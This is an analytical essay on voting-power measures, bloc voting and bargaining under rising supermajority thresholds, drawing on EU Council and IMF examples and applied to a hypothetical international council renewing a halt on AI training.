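Most studies of voting power use one of two other measures. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, uses the same swings as Coleman's measures. Its relative form divides a member's swings by the swings of all members, so the shares add up to 100 percent. Its absolute form divides the member's swings by the number of coalitions the other members can form, which is 16 in a council of five.

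The Shapley-Shubik index, named after the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, is based on the order in which members join a coalition. The member whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes is pivotal. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Five states can join in 120 orders. At a simple majority, A is pivotal in 42 of them, or 35 percent.

| Threshold | A's blocking power | A's relative Banzhaf index | A's Shapley-Shubik index | E's relative Banzhaf index | E's Shapley-Shubik index |
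|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.60 | 33.3% | 35.0% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 60 percent | 0.67 | 30.8% | 31.7% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| 70 percent | 0.75 | 27.3% | 26.7% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 80 percent | 1 | 28.6% | 35.0% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

A's share of all swings falls from 9 of 27 to 4 of 14, even though A gains a sole veto. The share falls because the other states gain blocking power too, some of them proportionally more. B's blocking power more than doubles, from 0.47 to 1, while A's rises by two thirds. Because shares must add up to 100 percent, they cannot all rise. A relative index can therefore show how A compares with B, but not how easily A can end a measure.

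The Shapley-Shubik index fails differently, because it can stay the same when a member's power to block changes. It gives A 35 percent both at a simple majority, where A needs at least one partner to block, and at an 80 percent threshold, where A can block alone. It gives E 10 percent at three of the four thresholds, although E's blocking power varies between 0.20 and 0.50 across those three.

The absolute Banzhaf index does not solve the problem, because A's score falls from 0.56 to 0.25 as the threshold rises to 80 percent. Leech shows that the index equals twice a member's blocking power multiplied by the council's power to act, which at 80 percent is 2 × 1 × 0.125. A's score is low because the council passes so little, even though A's blocking power is at its maximum. Identifying who can end a measure therefore requires keeping the two factors separate. In *Elephant in the Room*, Kleinowski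 similarly criticizes most classic indices for focusing on the chance of completing a winning coalition and ignoring blocking power.

Coleman also objected to the idea of power behind the Shapley-Shubik index. That idea comes from games where the winners divide a prize, such as offices that a successful candidate hands out to supporters. He thought that in most votes members decide on an action whose consequences for each of them are already fixed, so there is nothing to divide. A vote to renew a halt on AI training mostly fits his description, but less well if supporters of renewal can offer exemptions in return for votes, because an exemption is a kind of prize.

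Petróczy calculated the relative Banzhaf index of all 191 IMF members at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent. The American index falls from 23.26 percent at a 50 percent threshold to 2.91 percent at 85 percent, where it equals those of Japan, China and Germany. On this measure the United States seems to lose most of its power at 85 percent, even though it can block any decision alone at that threshold.

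The United States belongs to every winning coalition at 85 percent, so its Coleman blocking power is 1. Any other member's blocking power is its index divided by the American one. This is above 0.99 for Japan and about 0.89 for Brazil, which has only 2.22 percent of the votes, even though neither country can stop a proposal that all the others support.

These high values come from treating all coalitions as equally likely. Very few combinations of the 191 members reach 85 percent, and most of those that do have few votes to spare, so losing even a medium-sized member usually leaves them short of the threshold. A member has a sole veto only if its value is exactly 1. In a real vote with overwhelming support, a proposal could pass without Brazil's consent but not without that of the United States.

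### What researchers have found about the threshold

Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, studied how the threshold would affect a European Union council of 27 members, the size that the Treaty of Nice envisaged. To isolate this effect from changes in relative power, they recalculated the vote weights for each threshold from 51 to 99 percent so that each country's relative Banzhaf index stayed proportional to the square root of its population. Under a rule that Lionel Penrose derived in 1946, this gives every citizen the same indirect influence on the council.

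The council's power to act fell from 0.466 at a threshold of 51 percent to 0.197 at 60, 0.046 at 70 and 0.015 at 80. As in the council of five, every country's blocking power rose steadily until the threshold reached about 75 percent, while its absolute Banzhaf index fell. The results barely changed beyond about 77 percent.

This levelling-off depends on the adjustable weights. To keep relative power constant at high thresholds, Leech and Machover had to raise Germany's share of the votes toward 100 percent. A real council would probably keep the same weights from one renewal to the next. When Leech and Machover used the fixed weights from the Treaty of Nice, the power to act continued to fall toward that of a unanimity rule, under which only one of 134 million coalitions wins.

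Even if each government votes as most of its citizens want, the council can reach a decision that a majority of all EU citizens oppose. A higher threshold protects minorities of states partly by letting them block proposals that most citizens support. Leech and Machover also measured the gap between council decisions and public wishes, as the number of citizens who oppose a decision minus the number who support it, or zero when the majority gets its way. On average, the gap was more than four times as large at a threshold of 80 percent as at 51 percent.

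The Treaty of Nice set the threshold at about 74 percent. In a separate study of that treaty, Leech judged this too high for the Council to make decisions effectively.

Results for one set of weights may not hold for another, so some researchers draw the weights at random. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) treats every possible division of the votes as equally likely and averages the results. It gives an approximation for the average power to act, which the next table applies to a council of 15.

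| Threshold | Five states, A to E | 15 states, random weights | 27 states, Leech and Machover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 47% | 50% | 47% |
| 60 percent | 38% | 29% | 20% |
| 70 percent | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| 80 percent | 13% | 4% | 2% |

As the threshold rises, the power to act usually falls faster in larger councils. When each member is equally likely to vote for or against, the share of votes in favour tends to be closer to half in a council with many members, so high thresholds are harder to reach. This effect is weaker when a few members hold very large shares of the vote.

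Boratyn and colleagues also derived an upper limit for any fixed set of weights:

power to act ≤ exp(−2(*t* − ½)² / Σ*w*²),

where Σ*w*² is the sum of the squared vote shares. For the IMF this sum is 0.0476, so at 85 percent no more than about 0.6 percent of all coalitions can win. The limit is much less informative at lower thresholds. At 60 percent it allows up to 66 percent, while Petróczy's exact figure is 20.5.

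Boratyn and colleagues also found that the largest member's average Banzhaf share is considerably greater than its share of the votes just above a 50 percent threshold, then falls steadily as the threshold rises. Close to unanimity, every member has the same share because each can block alone. For any one set of weights, however, the share changes erratically. A's Banzhaf share, for example, rises slightly between 70 and 80 percent.

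A rising threshold makes it difficult to keep voting power in line with contributions. Petróczy found that IMF members' Banzhaf shares best match their vote shares at a threshold of 58 or 60 percent, depending on the measure of distance. At 58 percent, the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power with 16.49 percent of the votes. If states pay for influence, a rising threshold can give them roughly what they paid for at one step, but not at every step.

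A threshold can leave a state with votes but no influence. Petróczy mentions Luxembourg in the early Council of the European Community as probably the best-known case. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never raise the total from 11 to 12. With a threshold of 13, Luxembourg would have decided the outcome whenever the others cast exactly 12 votes in favour.

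Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* that, for some sets of weights, a change in the threshold can reduce every member except the largest from some power to none. They also calculated the largest possible change in each member's Shapley-Shubik index. In a council of five, it is 80 percentage points for the largest member, 50 for the second largest and 20 for the smallest. These are worst-case limits, and they allow thresholds below half. In the council of A to E, neither A's nor E's index changes by more than nine points.

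They also examined how hard it is to calculate these effects. A computer can quickly determine whether any threshold would leave a given member powerless. Deciding which of two thresholds gives a member more power is probably even harder than the difficult problems that computer scientists call NP. This is unlikely to matter for a council of 15 or 27 members, because a computer can check every coalition. Petróczy calculated exact indices even for the IMF's 191 members. *Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games* (2012), the journal version, adds experiments in which small changes to the threshold had a large effect on a member's power.

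Nearly equal votes do not guarantee nearly equal power either. In *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) assigned a large number of votes at random, each equally likely to go to any member. At most thresholds, the members had almost identical Shapley-Shubik indices. But when the threshold was close to a whole multiple of the average member's votes, the strongest member could have about twice the power of the weakest. They proved that this gap becomes small in large councils unless the threshold is near one of the extremes.

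Even in a small council, states with almost equal contributions can differ in their power to block a renewal. Suppose that 15 states contribute slightly different amounts, and so have between 6.5 and 6.8 percent of the votes each. A threshold of 80 percent corresponds to 12 average members, but some groups of 12 will have just over 80 percent and others just under it. Three of the larger states may therefore be able to block a renewal, while three of the smaller ones cannot.

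Changing the voting thresholds can make a council considerably easier or harder to block while barely altering its members' relative power. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) tested different combinations of the EU's two thresholds, one for the number of states and one for their population. Suitable changes could raise the share of winning coalitions from 13.2 to 20.8 percent without changing any country's Shapley-Shubik index by more than 3.5 percent of its value.

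### Do these measures need to know what states want?

None of these indices includes governments' preferences, so a coalition of close allies counts as no more likely than one of bitter enemies. The economist Max Albert called the approach "measurement without theory" in 2003. Leech (2003) replied in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that the approach is more general than Albert described and can produce important insights into systems such as qualified majority voting in the EU.

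In his earlier paper, Leech explained that he gives every coalition the same probability because each member has the right to vote either way, and the calculation is meant to measure the power that the rule itself gives them. He doesn't claim that governments vote at random. Researchers can add more realistic probabilities later, but they are then studying the power that members have in a particular political situation.

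Leech and Machover defended the assumption with a thought experiment in which you gain a million euros if a council passes a resolution and lose a million if it does not. You know the voting rule but nothing about the members' views, and one member offers to sell you its vote. They showed that the most you should pay, in millions of euros, is that member's absolute Banzhaf index.

In the council of five at a 70 percent threshold, 8 of 32 coalitions win, so your expected loss is €500,000. If you buy A's vote and cast it in favour, 7 of the 16 remaining coalitions win, and the expected loss falls to €125,000. A's vote is therefore worth €375,000. Someone who rejects such probabilities still has to accept or refuse the offer, and either choice implies a judgment about the odds.

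This is a good argument for people designing a voting rule for disputes nobody can foresee. Negotiators drafting a treaty on emergency measures cannot know which governments will be in office at the third renewal of a halt, or what those governments will think of it. Boratyn and colleagues extend the argument to the weights, which may also be unknown at that stage.

The argument is much weaker once an emergency has begun. By the first renewal, the members have already voted on the measure and explained their positions, and any sensible prediction of the result would take this into account.

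Preferences also seem to matter more as the threshold rises. Petróczy describes two studies in which Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues used regional ties, economic integration and trade to estimate how willing IMF members were to work together. In the later study, these preferences had a larger effect on power at higher thresholds, especially for smaller countries. In the earlier one, the group of countries that the Netherlands represents ranked above the United States at the 85 percent threshold. That ranking may reflect who is likely to join a winning coalition, but it cannot measure the ability to block, because the United States can stop such a decision alone and the Dutch group cannot.

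Sole vetoes and the list of blocking groups do not depend on any assumption about preferences, but the chance of renewal does. Suppose that each of the five states independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting renewal, instead of the 50 percent that makes all coalitions equally likely. At a threshold of 80 percent, the chance of renewal rises from 12.5 to 79 percent. A or B has withheld its votes in about nine out of ten failures. E's consent is decisive in 17 percent of successful renewals, down from 50 percent, while A's and B's consent is still necessary in all of them.

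## How bloc voting changes the result

The calculations so far assume that each state decides for itself. In real councils, governments often coordinate, and a group that votes together can block renewal on its own even when none of its members could. But a bloc can also make renewal more likely, because members with doubts about renewal may have to vote with their partners.

### Standing blocs, one-off groups and constituencies

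The members of a bloc always vote the same way. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) describes two ways a bloc can form. In an annexation, one member takes over the votes of others and uses them in its own interest, like a shareholder who buys up other people's shares. In an alliance, the members join voluntarily and agree on an internal voting rule that decides how they all vote in the council.

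A blocking minority does not have to be a bloc. For example, the Greek parties that prevented the election of a president in 2014 came together only for that purpose.

One-off groups also form among states. Minutes of the Council of the EU (2025) record that Sweden voted against the 2026 budget, while Austria, Finland, Hungary and the Netherlands abstained. Council minutes of another vote that year, on an agreement about the Energy Charter Treaty, show that Hungary voted against and Czechia, France, Malta and Austria abstained. Only Austria and Hungary belonged to both groups.

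A constituency is a more formal arrangement, in which several countries share one representative. According to the IMF, 25 executive directors run its daily business, and each is elected by a single country or a group of countries. Brookings (2016) mentions a constituency of 24 countries. The IMF's founding treaty requires a director to cast all of the group's votes "as a unit", so a director cannot split the votes when the countries disagree. Members of an informal alliance can vote against the others at any time, but a country in an IMF constituency is tied to its director's vote until the next regular election. These elections take place every two years.

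### A bloc in the council of five

In the example council, A has 30 votes, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 10. If C, D and E form a bloc, they have 45 votes. A and B together have 55, which is enough for a simple majority but not for the 60 percent needed at the first renewal, so the bloc gains a sole veto at that point. A and B still each gain a sole veto only when the threshold reaches 80 percent.

C, D and E could already stop a renewal at 60 percent if all three withheld their votes. If the bloc decides by majority, two of them are enough.

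| Threshold | Sole vetoes without the bloc | Sole vetoes with the bloc | Smallest groups of states that can block, with the bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | none | none | AB, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE |
| 60 percent | none | CDE bloc | AB, CD, CE, DE |
| 70 percent | none | CDE bloc | AB, CD, CE, DE |
| 80 percent | A, B | A, B, CDE bloc | A, B, CD, CE, DE |

D and E have only 25 votes, and blocking a renewal under a 60 percent threshold normally takes more than 40. If they form a bloc with C, they can outvote C within it, and all 45 of the bloc's votes then count against renewal.

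The bloc also removes some ways of blocking. At 70 percent, A and E could previously stop a renewal together. Once E has joined the bloc, C and D can outvote it, and its ten votes then count towards renewing a measure it wants to end. A cannot stop the renewal alone. This raises the council's power to act at this threshold from 25 to 37.5 percent. At 80 percent the bloc makes no difference, because any two of C, D and E could already block.

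If the bloc supports a renewal only when all three members agree, any one of them can end the measure alone from the 60 percent step onward, even E, which has a tenth of the votes.

### Why a bloc can make renewal more likely

A sole veto does not by itself make a renewal less likely. The next table covers a council of 15 members with equal votes, each with an 80 percent chance of supporting the measure at each vote. It compares 15 members who decide independently with three versions in which five members form a bloc. In the first version, the five follow a leader, who also has an 80 percent chance of supporting the measure. In the second, they decide by majority, and in the third, they support the measure only if all five agree.

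| Votes needed | All 15 separate | Five follow a leader | Five decide by majority | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 99.6% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 78.3% |
| 9 (60 percent) | 98.2% | 87.4% | 96.3% | 58.0% |
| 11 (70 percent) | 83.6% | 77.4% | 91.1% | 31.7% |
| 12 (80 percent) | 64.8% | 70.3% | 82.8% | 28.8% |
| All four votes, if independent | 53.0% | 44.5% | 71.3% | 4.1% |

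When five members follow a leader, the average number of votes in favour is still 12. But the total varies more from vote to vote, because five votes move together. Its standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.4 votes.

At low thresholds, this extra variation makes renewal less likely. Blocking a renewal that needs nine votes takes seven holdouts, and seven of 15 members rarely hold out when they vote independently. If the bloc withholds its five votes, only two more holdouts are needed, and at least two of the other ten members withhold their votes 62 percent of the time.

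When a measure needs 12 of 15 votes, four holdouts can block it. If the 15 members vote independently, four or more withhold their votes 35 percent of the time. If five of them vote as a bloc, the bloc can block the measure alone, but does so only 20 percent of the time. Otherwise all five vote for the measure, and it fails only if at least four of the other ten members hold out. Overall, the measure fails about 30 percent of the time with the bloc.

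How the bloc decides its vote matters more than whether the bloc exists. If its five members decide by majority, the bloc supports the measure 94 percent of the time, because three members would have to oppose it to change the bloc's vote. If all five must agree, the bloc supports the measure only 33 percent of the time.

The last row of the table assumes that each vote is independent of the one before, which is unrealistic. A government that supported a halt two months ago usually still has the same reasons to support it. If no government changed its position, a measure with 12 supporters would pass all four votes. The chance of surviving them would then equal the chance of getting 12 votes, which is 65 percent with separate members and 70 percent if five follow a leader. The bloc therefore lowers the chance of survival if votes are independent but raises it if positions are fixed. Real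 councils fall between these cases, since most positions persist but an election or a new accident can change several.

### When states gain by forming an alliance

Felsenthal and Machover studied when an alliance benefits all its members. They measured a member's influence with the absolute Banzhaf index, which is the chance that its vote decides the outcome if every other member is equally likely to vote either way. A member of an alliance decides the outcome only if its vote settles the alliance's internal decision and the alliance's votes settle the council's. Its influence is therefore

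influence inside the alliance × influence of the alliance in the council.

In one example, six members have one vote each and a proposal needs four. Each member's influence is 0.31. If three of them form an alliance, its influence is 0.88. If the alliance decides by majority vote, each of its members has half of that, or 0.44, and each outsider's influence falls to 0.13. If the alliance instead supports a proposal only when all three agree, each member has only 0.22 and would do better alone.

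An alliance of two can never increase the influence of both members. Its influence is the sum of their separate influences, and any internal rule either splits that sum equally or gives all of it to one member. At best, two equally influential members each keep the influence they had.

Three members may also disagree about whether an alliance is worthwhile. If C, D and E vote together and choose their position by majority, C's influence falls from 0.31 to 0.25 when the council needs a simple majority, while D's and E's each rise from 0.19 to 0.25. At a 60 percent threshold, D and E gain influence and C's is unchanged. At 70 percent all three gain, and at 80 percent the alliance has no effect on their influence. Under a rising threshold, an alliance that benefits all its members at one renewal may therefore reduce one member's influence at another.

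The theory grew out of a dispute about the EU. The political scientists Jan-Erik Lane and Reinert Mæland had calculated that if Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece voted as a bloc in the then 15-member Council, their combined share of power would fall from 32 to 25 percent. Lane and Mæland's critics, Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, asked why governments would form a bloc that reduced their power. Felsenthal and Machover replied that shares of power measure something other than influence, and that influence cannot simply be added up. If the bloc required three of its four members to agree, Italy's influence would rise from 0.11 to 0.13, and that of Portugal and Greece from 0.06 to 0.13.

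The four countries had 28 of the Council's 87 votes, and a proposal needed 62 to pass. Voting as a bloc, they could have blocked any proposal on their own, because the other members had only 59 votes. Under the three-out-of-four rule, Portugal and Greece could also have blocked a proposal by themselves, with ten votes between them instead of the 26 otherwise needed.

Large states have less reason to share their votes with small ones. Felsenthal and Machover found no internal rule under which Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could form an alliance without reducing the influence of at least one of them.

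An alliance can give influence to a state whose votes would otherwise never matter. In the six-member Council of 1958, Luxembourg's single vote could never decide anything. Felsenthal and Machover suggest in *Further reflections on the expediency and stability of alliances* (2006) that Luxembourg may have expected to vote with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had decided their joint vote by majority, Luxembourg would have had as much influence as its partners, and neither of them would have lost any.

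### More influence but less power to block

Under a simple majority with equal votes, an alliance that benefits its members always reduces the influence of outsiders. Felsenthal and Machover found that outsiders do not always lose influence when the threshold is higher. In a council of five where a proposal needs four votes, each member's influence is 0.25. If three members form an alliance that decides by majority, their influence rises to 0.38 each, and the two outsiders still have 0.25 each.

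The measure counts influence over both passing and stopping a proposal, so no state loses on it even though every state's blocking power falls. Blocking power drops from 0.67 to 0.50 for the alliance's members and to 0.33 for the outsiders. Before the alliance, any of the ten possible pairs of states could stop a renewal. Afterwards only four pairs can, because the two states must both be alliance members or both be outsiders. The share of coalitions that win doubles from 19 to 38 percent.

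The difference is even larger under unanimity, where each of the five members can initially veto alone. If three form a majority alliance, each one's influence doubles from 0.06 to 0.13, but it gives up its own veto. The two outsiders keep their vetoes, and the influence of each quadruples to 0.25. A state that mainly wants to be able to end a halt is therefore better off outside the alliance, even though membership counts as a gain in the theory.

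Outsiders gain more than members in this case, so members are tempted to leave and let the others keep the alliance going. Felsenthal and Machover concluded that only alliances of three or five members can be stable under unanimity.

Bloc voting can seriously disadvantage a member that disagrees with its partners. Suppose again that each member of the bloc of five that decides by majority has an 80 percent chance of supporting renewal. If one government wants the measure to end, its partners outvote it 82 percent of the time. It then has to vote for renewal, whereas outside the bloc it could at least have withheld its vote.

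It is unclear how much such calculations influence real governments. Felsenthal and Machover examined 77 governing coalitions in national parliaments and found that in 70 of them, at least one party lost influence by joining. They concluded that this kind of influence played no significant role in forming governments. It might matter more in international organisations, where members do not need to form an alliance, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

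### Bargaining inside a constituency

The game theorist Guillermo Owen developed another way to calculate power within groups. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) explains his model and applies it to the IMF. Owen divides the members into "a priori unions", groups that exist before the vote. The unions first bargain with one another as if each were a single member. The members of each union then bargain over its share of power, and each can base its claim on what it could achieve with the other unions if some of its partners did not cooperate.

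On the IMF board, the unions are the constituencies. One of them contains the Netherlands, Belgium and 14 smaller members. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues list it as having 275,140 votes in March 2025, slightly more than Germany's 267,796. The Netherlands and Belgium hold 56 percent of the group's votes. If the group decided by a majority of its own votes, these two could commit all of them whenever they agreed, including those of the other 14 members.

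*A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* treats the board roughly as a body in which countries vote within their constituency before the constituency votes. It finds that the system gives disproportionately large power to some smaller European countries, particularly Belgium and the Netherlands.

Owen's model fits a constituency less well during a vote, because the director must cast all the members' votes together and a dissatisfied country cannot move its own to the other side. That country can credibly threaten to leave only when the next election approaches.

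The index that Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues use also gives little information about who can end a measure. It counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members and divides power equally among their members. At a threshold of 85 percent, it gives the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom 5.9 percent of the power each, although only the United States can veto alone.

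### How often states vote together

The best recent evidence comes from the Council of the EU. In *The State of Consensus in the EU*, von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024) analysed more than 1,300 public votes held between December 2009, when the Treaty of Lisbon entered into force, and September 2023. A qualified majority would have been enough in these votes, yet no government voted against in almost 83 percent of them, including votes with abstentions. All governments voted in favour in only 64 percent.

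The lower figure is more relevant when a renewal needs the support of a set share of all members, because abstentions count against it. In roughly one vote in five, no government opposed the proposal but at least one withheld its support. Withheld support rarely threatens a proposal at the EU's normal threshold, and the Council rarely outvotes four or more states together.

Governments differ greatly in how often they are in the minority. Other Council members outvoted the United Kingdom 167 times, in 16 percent of the votes held while it was a member, but outvoted France only five times in the whole period. After Brexit, Hungary was in the minority most often.

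Poland and Hungary came closest to a standing bloc. Before Brexit the Council had outvoted them together only once, and they were much less united on other occasions. Between Brexit and September 2023 it outvoted them together six times, including three votes on justice and home affairs, and neither country voted for a proposal that the other voted against. An election in one country can break up a bloc between two renewals, and the change of government in Warsaw in December 2023 cast doubt on whether Poland and Hungary would stay together.

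Agreement in emergencies also appears to be temporary. EUmatrix's *EU Council* (2026) reports that unanimity recovered during the Covid-19 pandemic and the early phase of the war in Ukraine, then declined as ordinary politics returned. A small group of governments accounts for much of the dissent. Von Ondarza and Stürzer, however, found that the share of votes without open opposition rose slightly, from 82 percent before Brexit to 85 percent afterwards. The two findings are compatible because von Ondarza and Stürzer count a vote with abstentions as consensus, while EUmatrix does not count it as unanimous.

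The Council Monitor of SWP, the German research institute that collected these votes, records "no" votes, abstentions and non-participation separately, but some ambiguity remains. Denmark, for example, does not take part in some votes on the Schengen area because it has an opt-out, so its missing vote is not evidence of its opinion.

Voting records miss much of the disagreement that would matter for a renewal, because governments usually seek consensus before they vote. A final "yes" may mean only that a government has won a concession or given up, and proposals with strong opposition may never reach a vote. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found no case in which the Council outvoted Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia together, and they suggest that negotiations continue when all four object. The groups most able to block a proposal may therefore barely appear in the voting record.

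How governments vote under a moderate threshold is also a poor guide to how they would vote under a higher one. A government that expects to lose has little to gain from holding out, but it has much more leverage once its consent is necessary. The political scientist Michal Ovádek has counted 48 vetoes by governments on EU foreign policy, budget and enlargement decisions that required unanimity (Euronews, 2026). Hungary cast 21 of them and Poland cast seven.

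The IAEA board, a UN-related body, has less agreement on contested questions. In its three votes on Iran, China, Russia and Niger formed a small, stable group of opponents, while the number of abstainers changed. If a renewal had needed the votes of 80 percent of all members, these three and the one member that did not vote would have needed only four more holdouts to block it.

Three votes on the same dispute cannot show whether China, Russia and Niger had an agreement or held similar views about Iran. Felsenthal and Machover note that alliances in international organisations are often tacit and hard to detect. The clearest evidence of a bloc would be a government voting with its partners against its own preference, but voting records do not include preferences.

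## How states behave when the next vote will be harder

Under a rising threshold, every government knows that the next renewal will need more votes than the last. Supporters of a measure can try to win the extra votes or avoid needing them, while doubters can withhold their consent until they can get more in return for it.

### The price of a needed vote

Suppose that 11 of 15 states firmly support a halt on AI training and the other four have doubts. Each doubter would lose from renewal and will vote for it only in return for a concession worth at least as much as its loss. On a common scale, the four losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and renewal is worth 30 to the supporters as a group.

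At thresholds up to 70 percent, the supporters can renew the halt on their own. At 80 percent they need 12 votes, so they must win over any one of the four doubters. The doubter that would lose 1 from renewal cannot get more than 2 for its vote, because another doubter would accept 2. If renewal takes 14 votes, the supporters need three of the doubters. Each of the three can then get up to 4, which the fourth would accept. Under unanimity no doubter can be replaced, so the only limit on their demands is the 30 that renewal is worth.

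| Votes needed | Doubters needed | Least the supporters must pay | Most they might pay | Doubters needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 14 | 3 of 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 of 4 | 10 | 30 | 1 |

These prices apply only if the doubters compete with each other. They can demand more if enough of them to form a blocking minority agree to hold out together. When renewal needs 12 votes, all four would have to keep to the agreement, and any of them could break it by making a separate deal, but when it needs 14, two are enough to block it.

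*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) gives an example from local planning. In some American towns, 20 percent of the property owners in an area can stop an exception to the zoning rules. A developer therefore needs the consent of 80 percent, the same share as the last step of Ackerman's rule. Even a stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, because he may not find enough neighbours to join his protest. If every owner had to consent, the most stubborn one could hold out for the developer's entire gain.

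Bargainers also have reason to hide how much they want an agreement. In a council that needs unanimity, the 11 supporters are as necessary as the doubters, so some supporters may start to express doubts too. Buchanan and Tullock add that when more parties must agree, each feels less responsible for a failure and is more reluctant to give way. They still expect rational parties to reach a deal eventually, because the possible gains remain until the parties agree. But a renewal vote has a deadline, so the measure can lapse during the bargaining.

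When renewal periods are short, a state with doubts about a measure can trade its vote for a new concession at each renewal. Under Ackerman's timetable, a measure at the 80 percent stage needs six renewals a year, and a state that votes for one renewal in return for a concession is not committed to supporting the next.

Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system, had a rule in its early years that weakened holdouts over time. If its members could not agree unanimously, key decisions needed the American votes plus 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After 60 days, decisions on matters such as the budget and satellite launches needed only the American votes plus 8.5 percent, which the United States could find outside Europe. According to Forethought, the aim was to keep the Europeans from blocking decisions indefinitely. European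 governments therefore had 60 days to bargain for a better offer on these matters. A rising threshold has the opposite effect, because waiting makes a doubter's vote more valuable.

The prospect of paying for votes can also change what governments do before bargaining starts. Harstad (2005), in *Majority Rules and Incentives*, found that members of a club invest too little in preparing for joint projects if approval takes a large majority, because those who gain from a project must compensate those who lose. A state that spent money preparing its industry for a halt would bear renewal more easily, but it would then be more likely to pay for votes than to be paid for its own.

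In *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008), a larger majority requirement leads voters or districts to choose representatives more attached to the status quo than they are themselves. When a measure lapses by default, the equivalent would be a government sending a negotiator less willing to renew it than the government itself is.

### Decision costs and exploitation costs

Buchanan and Tullock treat the choice of a threshold as a trade-off. A higher threshold increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision, because more people must agree, but it reduces the harm a person can expect from decisions that others make against his wishes. The best threshold minimizes the sum of these two burdens.

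In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) look for a voting system that allows efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests, and consider all the major existing systems unsatisfactory. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they apply the same trade-off to states. A larger supermajority raises "decision costs", because more states must agree, and lowers "exploitation costs", because the council can outvote fewer of them. They predict that groups of similar states will choose lower thresholds, since their members have less to fear from one another.

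A council that includes rival AI powers has a harder time choosing a voting threshold. Buchanan and Tullock argue that near-unanimity requires too much bargaining to be practical in a sharply divided community, yet members fear one another too much to accept a lower threshold. They advise leaving fewer matters to collective decision in such communities. A rising threshold is a compromise, because it makes decisions easier to reach at the start of an emergency and limits members' losses from exploitation later.

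Raising the threshold at each renewal makes sense if the harm of being outvoted grows with time, as Ackerman argued it does for detention. A long halt likewise harms the restricted states more than a short one. But when a measure lapses by default, the states that wanted to renew it bear the danger. To restrain AI training without the council, they would have to persuade each host state separately. Buchanan and Tullock treat this kind of voluntary agreement as practically equivalent to unanimity, and warn that its bargaining costs may be so high that the harm continues. A high renewal threshold can therefore leave members with a harder negotiation outside the council than the one they avoided inside it.

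States can also protect themselves by keeping the right to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41 percent of organisations with unanimous voting have exit clauses, compared with 57 percent of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, which fits the idea that vetoes and exit rights are substitutes. Under a rising threshold, a reluctant state would most need an exit right at the beginning, when it has little chance of blocking the measure. Its departure would also do the most damage to an emergency response at that stage.

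### Ways to avoid the next vote

Supporters who expect to lose a later renewal can try to pass a stronger measure while they have the votes. If the treaty does not limit the length of the first measure, eight of 15 states could adopt a two-year halt and put off the harder votes until it ends. Ackerman's timetable prevents this by fixing the length of each stage, but supporters could still make the first measure broader or include steps that outlast it, such as dismantling computing clusters instead of switching them off.

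They could also turn the temporary measure into a permanent one. If permanent rules need nine votes and the next renewal needs 12, nine states have a reason to write the halt into the permanent rules. Ackerman would have barred governments from using emergency powers to change the basic laws on the legislature, courts and executive. Poland's constitution goes further and forbids changes to the constitution, the election laws and the emergency laws during an emergency. A treaty could freeze its voting rules in the same way. But forbidding all permanent rules during a halt would be a mistake, because one good reason for a halt is to give states time to negotiate them. The treaty could instead require at least as many votes to make the halt permanent as the next renewal needs.

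A doubter may prefer to trade its vote for something other than an exemption, such as a loan, a trade concession or support for its candidate in an election to another body. Supporters may prefer this too, because an exemption would weaken the halt. But the vote is then weaker evidence of whether the halt is necessary. Ackerman wanted the 80 percent step to test whether an overwhelming majority still saw an emergency, and 12 votes do not show that if one of them was given in exchange for a concession.

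States may also hold back evidence for later votes. Just after an accident, a government with alarming intelligence about an AI developer may not need it to win eight votes. It may do better to save some of it for a later renewal, when convincing one more state could decide the result. A doubting government has a similar reason to save evidence that the danger has passed. The council might then make its first decision without some of the information its members already had.

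Ackerman found one constitution, Ethiopia's, that dealt with control over information during an emergency, although he noted that the country's claim to be a democracy was contestable. Its parliament must set up an inquiry board when it declares an emergency. Within a month, the board must publish the names of everyone arrested under the emergency and the reasons for their arrest. The board also gives parliament its views on any request for an extension. A council could ask a standing technical body for such a report before every renewal vote, including the first, which would give governments less control over the timing.

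### Declaring a new emergency

States can most easily avoid a high renewal threshold by letting the measure lapse and adopting it again as a new one. Under Ackerman's remedy, the threshold for a new emergency falls back one step every two months. This also protects the doubters' bargaining power, since supporters who could start again with eight votes would not make concessions to win a renewal.

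But it doesn't stop a steady majority from coming back. The table assumes that each stage lasts two months, no state in a council of 15 changes its position, and a new declaration at first needs as many votes as the renewal that failed.

| Steady supporters | Renewal that fails | Months in force | Months before they can declare again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 percent (9 votes) | 2 | 2 |
| 9 or 10 | 70 percent (11 votes) | 4 | 2 |
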